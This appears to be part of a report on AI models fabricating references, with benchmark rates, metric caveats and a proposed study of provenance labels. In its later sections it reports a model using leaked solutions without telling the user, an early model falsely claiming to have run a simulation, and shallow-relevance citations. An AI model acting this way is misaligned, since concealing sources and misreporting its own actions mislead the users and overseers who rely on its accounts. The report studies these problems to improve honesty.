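| **GLM-4.5** | 21.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 21.8% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 23.5% |
| **Kimi K2** | 41.9% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 45.8% |
| **GPT-5** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 59.5% |
| **ERNIE 4.5 (21B)** | 71.9% |
| **UI-TARS-1.5 (7B)** | 78.6% |
| **Grok 4 Fast** | 80.0% |
| **Phi-4** | 87.5% |
| **Hunyuan-A13B** | 94.9% |

The title check seems reliable, since people who reviewed 400 references it had classed as invalid agreed on 392. But it ignores authors, venues and years, so the true share of faulty references is higher. On the other hand, the prompt required a fixed number of references, and a model that could stop early would probably invent fewer.

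The team ran the models with and without online search and found no consistent difference. However, they switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Models with a search tool also may not have used it. All 13 models date from December 2024 to September 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Before the test, the developer should also decide how to label invalid references pieced together from papers in the prompt. Most of Grok 4 Fast's references in artificial intelligence were made this way, from example papers, and all of its references in that field were invalid. Such a reference comes from the context, but no document there contains it. "Inferred" seems the best label, because "retrieved" would suggest that the reader can find the reference in a document.

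The team also asked the 13 models, with search enabled, to judge whether 100 references were valid. Half were not. The models' average accuracy was 38%, while guessing would give 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that the references were unusually misleading, so it probably understates how well models check ordinary references. The result is still a good reason not to let a model grade its own acceptance test.

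Published results for newer models mostly concern facts in general. Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has the same weights as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards. Anthropic tested it without search on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 and above every other Claude model. It declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

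A net score, the share right minus the share wrong, can't replace the separate counts. A model that gets 57% right and declines the rest scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 78% right and 21% wrong. Only the second would mislead a reader, on about one question in five.

None of these tests is about the origin of a model's answers. Anthropic's test of leaked answers comes closer. The company gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same software, and checked whether the model told the user where its answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this is a share of all the tasks or only of those in which the model found the answer. The sample was too small to show that Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5.

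The model could have copied the solution and named its source, much as it would for a retrieved citation, so the result suggests that a model may often omit a source it could report. But nobody asked the model for the source, and one trained to label every citation might do much better. The test also doesn't cover the harder task of telling recall from inference.

Anthropic found one sign that a model's internal activations can reflect that it is making something up. An early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed to have run a simulation in a chat where it had no way to run code. A tool that translates activations into words described the passage as a made-up account of an experiment. This is a single example, and the tool's descriptions could be wrong. If activations also distinguish invented references, training could teach models to base their labels on that signal.

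Checking whether cited sources exist may also become less useful as models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2 invoked "literature with only shallow contextual relevance". Only the count of useful citations would reveal this problem.

### How readers might respond

Labels can do harm even when most are right, because they may change what readers check. Of the 94 researchers whose survey answers *GhostCite* analyzes, 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of those who review papers said they don't inspect references thoroughly. These answers describe general habits, so they can't show whether a "recalled" label would make people check even less.

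Of the 200 citations, 55 are to works that don't exist: 14 marked "recalled", 40 marked "inferred" and 1 marked "retrieved". If readers without labels looked up half of all the citations and caught every false one they looked up, they would miss about 27 false citations.

Suppose that, with labels, readers look up 10% of the citations marked "recalled", 90% of those marked "inferred", and still half of those marked "retrieved". About 17 false citations would then get through. But if the "inferred" label raises checking only to 60%, about 29 would get through, slightly more than with no labels, because the reassurance readers take from the "recalled" label cancels the benefit of the "inferred" one.

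The developer can measure how labels affect readers' checking by giving three groups the same text, either with labels, without labels, or with a plain warning that some references may be false. The text should include a few invented citations marked "recalled" in the labeled version. The developer would count how many references each group opens and how many false ones remain in its finished work. If readers treat "recalled" as proof that a work exists, the label "from memory, not looked up" might help, and the developer could test it with the same experiment.
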